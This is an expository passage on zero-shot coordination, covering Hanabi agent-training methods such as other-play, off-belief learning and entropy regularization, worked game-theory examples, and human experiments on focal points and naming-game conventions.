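In 2020, Hu and colleagues measured how much worse agents play when paired with agents from separate training runs. They used the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest self-play method for Hanabi, and trained 12 agents, with three seeds for each of four network designs. They also tried adding other-play, in which each agent sees the deck with its own random recolouring, and an auxiliary task, in which the agent also learns to predict whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown.

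| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores barely differ, so a researcher looking only at them would have missed the problem. The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores more than other-play did, although it does not involve symmetry. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on facts and confident predictions, which makes private codes less likely.

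Other-play also allows some codes. "Red means play your first card" stops working when the colours are randomly swapped, but "any colour hint means play your fifth card" still works because it treats all colours alike. One of the other-play agents learned this second code, and it was the worst partner for the group's best agent. Other-play agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly with one another, while those with more complicated networks learned more varied strategies and scored lower.

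Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, and the researchers told them nothing about either. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points from games in which they lost all three lives. That happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

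The self-play agent in this trial came from an earlier release, not from the group of 12 that averaged 2.52 together. It was a poor partner for people even though it scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, which is close to the best cross-play score in the table.

### Off-belief learning

A Hanabi hint states a fact, such as which cards are red, and may also carry a coded message. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to train agents to use the fact and ignore any coded message. They illustrated it with a small game, now often called Cat and Dog.

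Hayler and colleagues have language models write policies for cooperative two-player games like this one. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice can switch a light on or off, accept a penalty to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, or end the game for a reward of 1. If she doesn't end the game, Bob can either end it himself for a small reward or name a pet, which earns the pair 10 if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong. In the original version, the penalty for removing the barrier is 5 and the reward when Bob ends the game is 0.5.

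Alice and Bob score 10 if they both use the code "on for cat, off for dog" or both use the opposite code, but they lose 10 if each uses a different one. Removing the barrier requires no code and scores 10 − 5 = 5.

Off-belief learning works as follows:

1. The designer picks a starting policy, π₀, which usually acts at random.
2. At each turn, the agent works out which hidden facts are likely, on the assumption that π₀ chose every past action.
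3. It estimates a value Q(a) for each action a it could take. For this it draws hidden facts from that belief and assumes that all players follow the new policy, π₁, from then on.
4. It takes action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T), where T is a small temperature.

In Cat and Dog, an Alice who acted at random would use the light without regard to the pet, so Bob would learn nothing from it. Guessing would earn him 0 on average, so he bails out for 0.5. If the barrier is gone, Bob can see the pet, whatever Alice's reason for removing it. Alice compares 0.5 for the light, 1 for bailing out and 5 for removing the barrier, and she removes it. In ten training runs, off-belief agents earned 5 with every partner. Self-play agents earned 10 in about half of the pairings and lost 10 in the rest.

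The method has a unique solution for a given π₀ and T, as working backwards shows. On the last turn, an action's value depends only on the rewards and the agent's beliefs, and π₀ fixes the beliefs. This determines what π₁ does on the last turn, which determines the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start. But in ordinary self-play, the beliefs depend on the policy the agents are still learning, so several combinations of beliefs and policies can be consistent with each other.

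A designer can repeat off-belief learning with π₁ as the new starting policy. A level-2 agent then interprets hints as if they came from a partner who shares useful facts. In two-player Hanabi, level-1 agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, which shows that a team can score nearly 21 without any private code. At level 4, the scores were 24.10 and 23.76. Other-play agents with the same kind of network scored 24.14 in self-play and 21.77 in cross-play. They also needed a list of the game's symmetries, which off-belief learning does not require.

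The uniqueness proof assumes that players take turns. In the lever game, both agents move at once, so there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play that can end at either lever. A designer could have the agents move in turn and hide the first move from the second player. With a random π₀, the second player treats the first player's move as random, so it picks a lever at random, and the first player can do no better than to pick at random too. If π₀ pulled left 60% of the time, both agents would learn, at a low temperature, to pull left. But their agreement would come from π₀, which the designers would have to share.

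### Learning which conventions are interchangeable

How well other-play works depends on its list of symmetries, and a strict list can leave out conventions that are interchangeable in practice. Suppose that matching on one option gives a reward of 1 immediately, while matching on another gives the same reward one step later. Swapping the options changes the rules, so the swap is not a symmetry of the game, but two teams could still easily settle on different options.

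In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) therefore look for relabellings that turn every optimal policy into another optimal policy, whether or not they leave the rules unchanged. The policies must include some exploration, so that the relabelling also has to make sense in situations that optimal play rarely reaches. In their Hanabi experiment, each simulated designer trained six policies by self-play and froze them. For each of 64 random swaps of two actions, the designer then trained a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still scored well. The designer kept the 11 best relabellings, used them for other-play, and entered the best of the five resulting policies.

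With five designers per group, the average cross-play score was 4.02 for plain self-play, 8.61 for other-play with all 120 recolourings of the deck, and 21.64 for the learned relabellings. Self-play scores were close to 24 in each group. The median cross-play score for the plain self-play agents was 0.12, so most of their average comes from a few compatible pairs.

Other-play's cross-play score was 8.61 in this experiment, 21.77 in the comparison with off-belief learning, and 22.07 with the auxiliary task. These experiments used different underlying learning algorithms, so a score for other-play is hard to interpret without knowing which algorithm was used.

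The learned relabellings did less well in OvercookedV2, based on a video game where cooks prepare and deliver soup together. They raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because the agents became much worse at cooking with the partners they had trained with.

Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that the method also fails in the repeated two-lever game, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns agents that keep choosing the same lever after a match into agents that switch levers together.

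### One policy from every starting point

The best cross-play scores in Hanabi have since come from changing one number in a standard algorithm. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used independent proximal policy optimisation, a common policy-gradient method. It includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, which is the entropy of the policy,

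H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

multiplied by a coefficient α. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the agent always takes the same one. Designers usually keep α small, since its purpose is to stop agents from settling on a habit before they have explored.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every cooperative game of the kind they study, with finitely many situations and actions and a fixed maximum length, has a finite threshold α′. When α exceeds this threshold, learning has exactly one resting point, which agents reach from any initial policy. The policy at that point respects every symmetry of the game, so it gives the same probability to options that differ only in their labels. Agents from different runs therefore score as well together as they do with their own partners.

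The proof starts from the case where only the bonus matters. The only resting point is then the policy that chooses uniformly at random. If rewards count for a little, this resting point moves slightly but remains the only one nearby. There are no others further away, because a strong bonus pulls every policy into that neighbourhood, however extreme it was at the start. The resting point must also respect the game's symmetries. Relabelling it by a symmetry gives a resting point, and since there is only one, the relabelling must leave it unchanged.

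The theorem covers idealised agents. Their policy is a table with a separate entry for every action after every possible history, and they follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also stated that learning with ordinary steps and noisy gradient estimates would almost surely reach the same policy. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part in an erratum after finding a mistake in the proof, though they still believe the statement is true. Real agents use neural networks and noisy estimates, so experiments are needed to test whether they behave as the theorem describes.

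The form of the bonus also matters. In the theorem, the bonus rewards an agent for being unpredictable in its current situation, not for reaching situations where it can be unpredictable later. If agents also receive future bonuses, a convention that leads to an extra round with ten meaningless choices becomes more attractive as α grows, so a high α would encourage agents to break the symmetry.

A policy with a strong entropy bonus wastes many moves. Forkel and colleagues therefore changed the agents after training so that they always take their most likely action. In Hanabi, these were the results:

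| Players | α | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, at a loss of only 0.03 points in self-play. With four players, the cross-play score rose from almost zero to almost perfect.

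Each score comes from only four training runs, or five for the five-player game, because a run took more than 40 hours with two players and more than 100 with five. Forkel and colleagues note that the usual standard error for cross-play is not statistically correct, since pairings that share a run are not independent, but they used it in this table to allow comparison with earlier work. Luck is unlikely to explain the high scores, because Hanabi allows far more than two codes and the same change appeared with every number of players. The researchers also trained new agents for the two-player result after choosing α, so they did not just report their luckiest runs.

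The low score of 15.45 is less certain, because four runs with the same listed settings scored 22.78 in a separate test. A coefficient of α = 0.05 also does not reliably produce high cross-play scores when other settings change. With α held at 0.05, cross-play fell from 24.48 to 16.18 when agents relied somewhat more on their own value estimates and less on observed rewards. Forkel and colleagues suggest that errors in those estimates can favour one of several symmetric options and so start a convention.

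### The threshold in the lever game

The two-lever game is simple enough to calculate the threshold exactly. Let x and y again be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 pull left. With the entropy bonus, agent 1 tries to increase

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) + α[−x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)].

The slope with respect to x is

2y − 1 − α ln(x/(1 − x)),

and setting it to zero gives

x = σ((2y − 1)/α), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

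The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, y = σ((2x − 1)/α). Both equations hold when x and y are 1/2, so choosing by coin toss is always a resting point.

The sigmoid is steepest at z = 0, where its slope is 1/4. If y differs from 1/2 by some amount, x can therefore differ from 1/2 by at most 1/(2α) times that amount:

|x − 1/2| ≤ |y − 1/2|/(2α) and |y − 1/2| ≤ |x − 1/2|/(2α).

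When α is above 1/2, the factor 1/(2α) is below 1, so each difference would have to be smaller than the other unless both were zero. Since that is impossible, both differences must be zero, and coin-tossing is the only resting point.

When α is below 1/2, two more resting points appear, one for each convention. At α = 0.4, both agents pull left about 86% of the time at one of these points and about 14% at the other. At α = 0.25, the figures are about 98% and 2%. When both agents pull left about half the time, a learning step of size η multiplies their joint leaning towards left by about 1 + (2 − 4α)η, so a small leaning grows if α is below 1/2 and shrinks if α is above 1/2.

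Above the threshold, the agents score 1/2 both with their own partners and with strangers, so the gap closes without the agents agreeing on a convention. When nothing distinguishes the options, a policy that respects every symmetry must choose at random. High entropy, like other-play, can therefore prevent arbitrary conventions, but it can't create a shared one.

Always taking the most likely action does not help either. If both levers are exactly equally likely, the agent still has to choose at random. If small training errors make one lever slightly more likely, the agent always chooses that lever, but which lever it is can differ between runs. When both players in a run share a network, as they do in the Hanabi experiments, the self-play score then returns to 1 while the cross-play score stays at 1/2.

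### When high entropy misses a safe option

High entropy works well when the game has an option that separately trained agents can safely use together and that still looks good to agents that act fairly randomly. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, two options each give a reward of 2 if both agents choose the same one, and −2 if one agent picks each. A third option gives 1 whatever the partner does. Somewhere between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2, the agents switched from committing to one of the first two options to all choosing the third.

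But suppose that matching on either of the first two options gives a reward of 3, matching on the third gives 2, and any mismatch gives 0. Two strangers should choose the third, which guarantees them 2. Yet a nearly random partner is about equally likely to choose any option, so the options worth 3 look better. Agents trained with high entropy end up guessing between those two and average 1.5. For the same reason, they would miss the 0.9 lever that other-play finds in the ten-lever game.

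A similar limit appears in Cat and Dog. Forkel and colleagues set Bob's bail-out reward at 1 and tested two penalties for removing the barrier. With a penalty of 3, the best policy without a code earns 7, and agents learned it when α was between 8.1 and 8.5. With a penalty of 8, the best policy without a code earns 2, but with high entropy Alice bailed out and earned 1.

At a resting point, an agent takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected reward. With α at 8.3, Bob names the pet correctly only 70% of the time even when he can see it. He bails out 24% of the time and names the wrong pet 6% of the time, so his move earns the pair about 6.6 on average. With the lower penalty for removing the barrier, removing it is therefore worth 3.6, more than the 1 Alice gets by bailing out. With the higher penalty, it is worth −1.4.

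A lower coefficient would make Bob more reliable but bring back the codes, so no single coefficient produces the best policy without a code. At a price of 8, removing the barrier beats bailing out only when α is below about 4. By the same kind of calculation as in the lever game, agents keep forming private codes for the light until α reaches about 8. This matches the experiments, in which Bob still had a private reading of the light at 7.9 but not at 8.1.

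In larger games, researchers have to find the threshold by trial. Forkel and colleagues ran training 48 times for each value of α on the original Overcooked. In some kitchens, cross-play kept improving up to α = 0.5, although the earlier studies they cite had used at most 0.1. But in Yokai, a recent environment that tests how well agents track one another's beliefs, they found that the gap closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

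### Finding a signal during play

Even if no option stands out at the start of a game, one may emerge as the agents play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026) applies this idea to a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. The agents have seven steps to prepare before each chooses privately.

The proposed method, MATE, combines other-play with a form of shared gaze. Each agent's network has an attention map, which shows how much weight the network gives to each part of the image. At every step, the agent receives its partner's map from the previous step. Training also rewards the agent for attending to the objects its partner is about to attend to. Two agents that look at different cards at first can then notice where the other is looking and gradually settle on one card.

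The researchers trained 48 runs of each method. Ordinary self-play agents matched perfectly with their own partners, but in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other runs, they matched only at the chance rate of 1 in 5. Other-play agents matched at the chance rate with both kinds of partner. High entropy never raised cross-play above chance. Even at α = 100,000, a gap between self-play and cross-play remained when agents took their most likely action, as we would expect if each run turns tiny errors into a habit. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with agents from other runs. Without other-play, the partner's map or the training on objects, cross-play fell back to chance.

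These scores are high but could be higher. Two players who each looked at one card per step could start at random, toss coins to choose between their two cards until they both chose the same one, and then stay there. They would have met by the seventh step about 99% of the time.

Shared attention also helped in a foraging game where two agents must collect apples together and several apples are equally good targets. MATE agents scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for ordinary self-play agents. In OvercookedV2, MATE agents scored 132.2 and high-entropy agents scored 125.3, but the standard error of the second score is 14.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. MATE also requires agents to read each other's attention maps, which agents built by different companies could not do without a common format.

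Agents can instead watch what their partner does. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a game of 16 rounds in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob guesses the number and then learns the answer. Alice might use any of 24 one-to-one codes, but Bob can work out the whole code after seeing the signals for three different numbers. The paper proposes training Bob with many partners, grouping those that score well together in the cross-play matrix, and preparing a separate policy for each group. During play, Bob works out which group his partner resembles and uses that group's policy. With a large pool of training partners, this did better than a single policy trained to suit all of them. This game is easier than the lever game, though, because Alice keeps her code while Bob adapts. If both adapt at once, they may still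 fail to agree on a code.

Agents can also form new arbitrary conventions around signals that arise during play. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) trained up to 1,000 agents to guess a hidden fact, either 0 or 1, and rewarded them for being right and for agreeing with their neighbours. Other-play prevented the agents from settling on a common first guess, so they could agree only after seeing one another's guesses for several rounds. But when the researchers rewarded only agreement, agents began to use their private evidence about the fact as a reference point. They could all move towards it or all move away from it, and both rules earned the same reward. The researchers removed the private evidence in that case to prevent the convention.

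### Partners from outside the experiment

A high cross-play score shows that a training method consistently produces agents that are compatible with each other, but those agents may still play poorly with other partners. Hu and colleagues tested this in their 2021 experiments by pairing Hanabi agents with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot, which came from one of the other-play runs, uses number hints to tell a partner to play a card. Colour Bot mainly uses colour hints, and Clone Bot imitates games played by people online.

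| Method | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-play agents did well with one another largely because all the runs came to rely on number hints. With a partner that relied on colours, their score dropped to 4.05. K-level agents, which learn by responding to a simpler version of themselves, had lower cross-play scores than other-play agents but were much better partners for the human-like Clone Bot. Hu and colleagues present off-belief learning's results as evidence that compatibility between runs carries over to new partners. It did carry over for off-belief learning, but even its level-4 agents scored seven points lower with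 Clone Bot than with one another.

Runs of one algorithm usually share their code, network design, reward scale and order of actions, and any of these could favour one convention. For this reason, Treutlein and colleagues proposed that designers should each build the algorithm separately, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how robust these methods are to implementation details. Forkel and colleagues varied the entropy coefficient between partners and found that Hanabi agents remained almost perfectly compatible when both coefficients were high and close together. This is a wider test than changing only the seed, but both partners still ran the same program.

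The usual tests also give both partners exactly the same task. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) argue that this is rarely true in complex real settings, where designers may describe the same problem slightly differently. The researchers train agents on many versions of a task while showing each agent only an inaccurate description of the version it is playing.

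In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used a large collection of human games to build Hanabi agents that imitate people and stand in for human partners. Other researchers can test their own agents with these imitators on a controlled server, which makes it harder to train directly with the test partners. They receive only 3,079 of the human games, which encourages methods that need little human data.

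## Laboratory experiments with people

Two strangers who must name the same side of a coin usually both say "heads". Heads and tails pay the same, and agents trained separately would match only half the time. Experimenters have studied how people coordinate in such games since the 1950s, first with pairs of strangers and later with groups that form a convention as they play.

### Schelling's questions

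The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points with a set of informal puzzles, which he included in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He put each puzzle to at most 42 people and told them to give the same answer as a partner they could not talk to. In *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, Abitbol (2009) put slightly reworded versions of the puzzles to 199 people from 45 countries.

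| Task | Schelling's respondents | Abitbol's respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads, 86% | Heads, 69% |
| Choose from 7, 100, 13, 261, 99 and 555 | One of the first three, 90% | One of the first three, 67% |
| Choose one of 16 squares in a grid | Upper left, 59% | Upper left, 18% |
| Write a positive number | 1, 40% | 7, 16% |
| Choose a time of day to meet | Noon, virtually all | Noon, 30% |
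| Split $100 into piles A and B | 50/50, 88% | 50/50, 83% |
| Choose a meeting place on a map | The bridge, 88% | The bridge, 25% |

These percentages are the share of people who chose an answer, not the chance that two people would match. In Schelling's coin question, 36 of 42 people said heads, so two of them drawn at random would match about 75% of the time. In the grid, two people would both choose the upper left square about 35% of the time. Two people guessing at random would choose the same square 1 time in 16.

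Schelling thought that people solve such puzzles by finding a clue that each expects the other to find too. "Any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key", he wrote. The clue might be a precedent, a symmetry, an accident of layout or something the two know about each other. He asked people who lived around New Haven where in New York they would go to meet a stranger, and most chose Grand Central Station, where their trains to the city arrived.

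Abitbol's respondents agreed less on every question in the table, and the percentages understate how much less often they would match. With 69% saying heads, two respondents paired at random would match only 57% of the time. Culture may be the reason, but Abitbol also recruited people by email from the online community of TED Talks, paid them nothing and could not check that they understood the game. Within the sample, answers did not differ clearly between cultural groups. Only the question about meeting times crossed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and with nine questions, the probability that at least one would do so by chance is more than one in three. Telling half the respondents that their partner came from another culture made no clear difference either.

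### Choosing freely and choosing to match

People who say "heads" may be matching by accident, because "heads" is what comes to mind. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They divided 178 people into two groups and gave both the same questions. People in one group could give any answer, while those in the other tried to match a partner's answer.

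| Question | Most common free answer | Most common answer when matching |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads, 76% | Heads, 87% |
| A number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |
| A day of the year | 25 December, 6% | 25 December, 44% |
| A boy's name | John, 9% | John, 50% |

Shared habit explains much of the coin result, since most people said heads even when they had no reason to match, but it explains little of the other results. Two people choosing a boy's name freely would both say John less than 1% of the time, compared with about 25% for two people trying to match.

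Mehta and colleagues distinguished three ways an option can stand out. An option has primary salience if people tend to pick it when they have no reason to choose one over another. It has secondary salience if people choose it because they expect others to pick it. It has Schelling salience if it follows from a rule that would produce a match if both players used it, such as "take the smallest positive number". The comparison between the two groups shows that people do more than follow primary salience, but it does not fully separate the other two. The number question comes closest to separating them, because players trying to match would have said 7 if they had only predicted other people's free choices, but they said 1.

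Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, repeated the comparison with 301 people in the United States, recruited online in November 2025. They asked 12 open questions, such as "name a city in the world", and took steps to stop participants from using chatbots for answers. Two people gave the same answer 14% of the time when they chose freely and 31% of the time when they could win a $1 bonus for matching. A third group could win the bonus by giving different answers, and agreed only 4% of the time. People therefore know which answers are popular well enough to choose or avoid them. But those who tried to match still failed more than two thirds of the time, even though they shared a country and a language.

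### Why choose the option that stands out?

The usual theory of rational choice has trouble explaining any of this. Suppose that heads stands out to both players. You should say heads if you think your partner is more likely than not to say it, but your partner's choice depends in the same way on what they expect you to say. This reasoning is circular, and it would support tails just as well. In 1989 the philosopher Margaret Gilbert used this objection against Lewis, who had relied on salience to explain how conventions begin. She argued that an option's salience does not by itself give rational players a reason to choose it. An explanation therefore has to assume something about how people think, and most research has focused on two assumptions.

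Level-k theory assumes that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player picks whatever appeals to them, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to the level below. If level-0 players say heads with probability h, a level-1 player says heads whenever h is above 1/2, and so does everyone at a higher level. A slight bias towards heads is therefore enough to make all the reasoning players match, provided they know which way the bias goes. Their reasoning is not circular because level-0 players do not reason about their partners.

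In team reasoning, a player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?" The player then follows the rule that would be best for both players if both followed it. This is close to the idea behind other-play. If two rules are equally good, team reasoning doesn't settle which one to follow, which is the same gap that Goyal and Janssen found in the theory of repeated play. The player also has to trust the partner to reason the same way.

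The theories make different predictions when the option people like is not the easiest to single out. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes an earlier test by Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden. Dutch participants saw a list of Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, of which only Mannheim is not a capital. Only 17% guessed that someone choosing freely would pick Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to match, as team reasoning predicts. English participants saw Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Of these participants, 51% guessed Paris and 61% chose it, which fits level-k theory. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people are good at recognising which kind of reasoning a situation calls for.

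Gneezy and Rottenstreich reached a less favorable conclusion. They gave students a choice of two American presidents and one Chinese city, and varied how famous each was. Students shuffled cards before choosing, so that they could not match by taking the first option. Some guessed what another student had picked freely, some tried to match a partner, and the rest looked for the option that differed from the others. Correct guesses and successful matches earned $5. The table gives the share of students who chose the city, and its last column gives the chance that two students trying to match would have matched.

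| Options | Guessing a free choice | Trying to match | Looking for the different one | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% | 47% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 76% | 74% | 94% | 58% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% | 34% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% | 33% |

Most students chose the city when the other options were two obscure presidents. When the presidents were Lincoln and Washington, students matched only about as often as people choosing at random. Yet students who were looking for the option that differed from the others picked Shanghai so consistently that two of them would have matched 87% of the time. So the students could see the focal point but did not think to use it, apparently because the famous names made them think about which one was most popular.

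Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with three equilibria, two of which differed only in their labels. Team reasoning always led to the third, but players used team reasoning less when both of them would have earned more at the other two. The ten-lever game has the same structure, so the result suggests that many people would not choose the 0.9 lever, as other-play agents do, and would instead guess among the levers that pay more.

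### Small differences in payoff

Focal points work much less well when the players' preferences differ even slightly. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs choose between two options labelled X and Y. In one version, each player earned $5 for any match. In the others, player 1 earned a little extra for matching on Y, and player 2 earned the same extra amount for matching on X.

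| Payoff for a match on the worse and better option | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A payoff difference of ten cents brought the match rate below that of two people tossing coins. Most player 1s chose X and most player 2s chose Y, so each gave up ten cents trying to match the other. Level-k theory can explain this. If both players expect their partner to go for the larger payoff, each will choose the option that pays the other more, and they will fail to match. The best-reply learners that keep swapping levers fail for the same reason. With larger differences, most players chose the option that paid them more, and pairs still failed to match more than half the time.

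The same thing happened with much better-known labels. When University of Chicago students chose between the Sears Tower and the AT&T Building for an imaginary prize of $100 each if they matched, 90% chose the Sears Tower. When one player would get $101 for matching on one building and the other player would get $101 for matching on the other, only about 60% chose the Sears Tower, and the chance of a match fell from 82% to 52%. According to the *Web Appendix* by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, the instructions asked students to imagine that they were playing another student.

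Most of these experiments used students and paid them a few dollars. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes made people more likely to match on the salient label when the payoffs were equal, but did not help when the payoffs differed between the players. Small payments may therefore make people look worse at pure matching games than they are. Student samples probably have the opposite effect, because undergraduates at one university have read the same signs and taken the same trains, and a mixed population would have fewer such clues to use.

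### Matching without shared names

People succeed at these games because they share names for the options, so their success is consistent with the proof that strangers with private names for n options match only once in n tries. Schelling's respondents all read the words "heads" and "tails" and knew which usually comes first. Their shared culture helps them coordinate, as a common ranking of the levers helps Boutilier's agents. Agents that learn from scratch in separate runs lack this background. Even when their levers happen to have the same numbers, they don't learn in training how a stranger will interpret a number. This is also why the people who played Hanabi with trained agents found some of them such poor partners.

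In *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000), Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy tested how people coordinate when the options have no names. In Crawford and Haller's theory, players can use their earlier choices to tell such options apart. Blume and Gneezy found that people did learn in this optimal way, but only when the task required little thought and there was little irrelevant information to distract them. Otherwise, people could fail to use the best strategy even when a game had exactly one.

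The structure of the options can also single one out, though it takes some thought to notice. In a later experiment, Blume and Gneezy used a disc with five equal sectors, two black and three white. One white sector sits between the two black ones, and the other two white sectors sit next to each other. Each player may see the disc turned or flipped over, so the players can't coordinate on "the top one" or "the one on the left". The two black sectors are mirror images of each other, as are the two adjacent white ones, so the white sector between the black ones is the only one that both players can identify for certain.

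A player who notices this still has to wonder whether the partner has noticed. Suppose the partner finds the special sector with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the two black sectors at random. Choosing the special sector then succeeds with probability r, and choosing a black one succeeds with probability (1 − r)/2. The special sector is the better choice only if

r > (1 − r)/2, or r > 1/3.

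So a clever player who expects most partners to miss the pattern should ignore it. Other-play agents don't face this doubt because their designers assume that every partner uses the same method, and Crawford and Haller's players don't because the theory assumes everyone is fully rational.

### The naming game

In everyday life, most conventions belong to groups whose members never agree on anything all together. The naming game is a simple model of how such a group can settle on a word. Luc Steels, a researcher in artificial intelligence, developed it in the 1990s to study how language could arise among robots, and in its simplest version it works like this:

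1. Two agents meet at random. One is the speaker and the other is the hearer.
2. The speaker says a name for an object, choosing at random from the names in its memory. If its memory is empty, it invents one.
3. If the hearer already knows that name, the meeting is a success, and both agents forget every other name.
4. If the hearer does not know the name, it adds the name to its memory.

Suppose Ana invents "Mira" and tells Ben, and then Carl invents "Lena" and tells Ben, so Ben knows both names. If he then says "Mira" to Ana, they succeed and he forgets "Lena". If he says "Lena" instead, Ana learns it and also knows both. Across a large group, the number of names in use grows at first because most agents start by inventing their own. Later it shrinks because agents forget the alternatives after each success. A name that many agents know succeeds more often, so it survives more often and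 spreads further. Once everyone knows only the same name, no further change is possible.

Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli published a human version in 2015, with groups of 24, 48 and 96 people who played online. In each round, a computer paired the players and showed them a photograph of a face, which stayed the same for the whole game. Both partners typed a name at the same time, so neither was the speaker or the hearer. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, and then saw what their partner had typed. The players did not know how many others were in the group, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

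The researchers varied who could meet whom. In one arrangement, the players formed a ring and each met only the four nearest to them. In another, each had four partners from anywhere in the group. In the third, anyone could meet anyone. In the first two arrangements, clusters of people in different parts of the network used different names. In the third, one name took over the entire group, including in the larger groups.

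People agreed more widely when they kept meeting strangers. A player on the ring meets the same four people repeatedly, so neighbours soon find a name that works among them. They then have little reason to change, and two neighbouring clusters can keep using different names. A player who meets everyone has more trouble finding a match at first, because the partners all use different names. But no group is separate enough to keep its own name in use, and everyone hears more of whichever name has taken a small lead. That lead grows much as a slight shared preference does when two agents learn the lever game together.

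This is good evidence that a group can form a convention without a leader, a vote or any wish for general agreement. It is weaker evidence that a group can break symmetry from nothing, because the players already knew thousands of names, some far more popular than others. The players could also tell at once when two names were the same, an ability that agents in the single-round proof are not assumed to have.

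### Overturning a convention

A group can abandon an established name if enough people insist on another. Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Baronchelli tested how many it takes in an experiment published in 2018. The 194 participants played the naming game in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added players working for them who always used the same alternative name. These committed players made up about 15% to 35% of each group.

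When committed players made up less than 25% of the group, they won over about 6% of the others on average. When they made up 25% or more, between 72% and 100% of the group adopted the new name. In one case, a group that switched to the new name had only one more committed player than a group that did not.

A simple calculation, similar to the model the researchers used, shows why a minority can be enough. Suppose that ordinary players remember their last M partners and use whichever name most of them used, choosing at random after a tie. Let c be the share of committed players and x the share of all players who currently use the new name. An ordinary player's memory then holds a majority for the new name with some probability f(x), and in the next stage the share becomes

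x ← c + (1 − c) f(x).

With M = 12 and c = 0.20, few ordinary players happen to meet enough committed ones to switch, and x stops rising at about 21%. With c = 0.25, the first converts win over others, who win over more, and x climbs until nearly everyone has switched. The threshold for c is about 24%, but it depends heavily on memory. It drops to 1/9, or about 11%, if players remember only three partners, and approaches one half if they remember a very large number.

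The 25% figure therefore applies to people who give up a name after a few bad rounds and lose only a little money while they change, not to human behaviour in general. Drivers in a country that keeps left would be much harder to convert, because the first to switch would crash before they could persuade the rest. The direct evidence for the figure is also thin, since each of the ten groups counts as one observation and only a few were near the threshold.

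## Experiments with language-model agents

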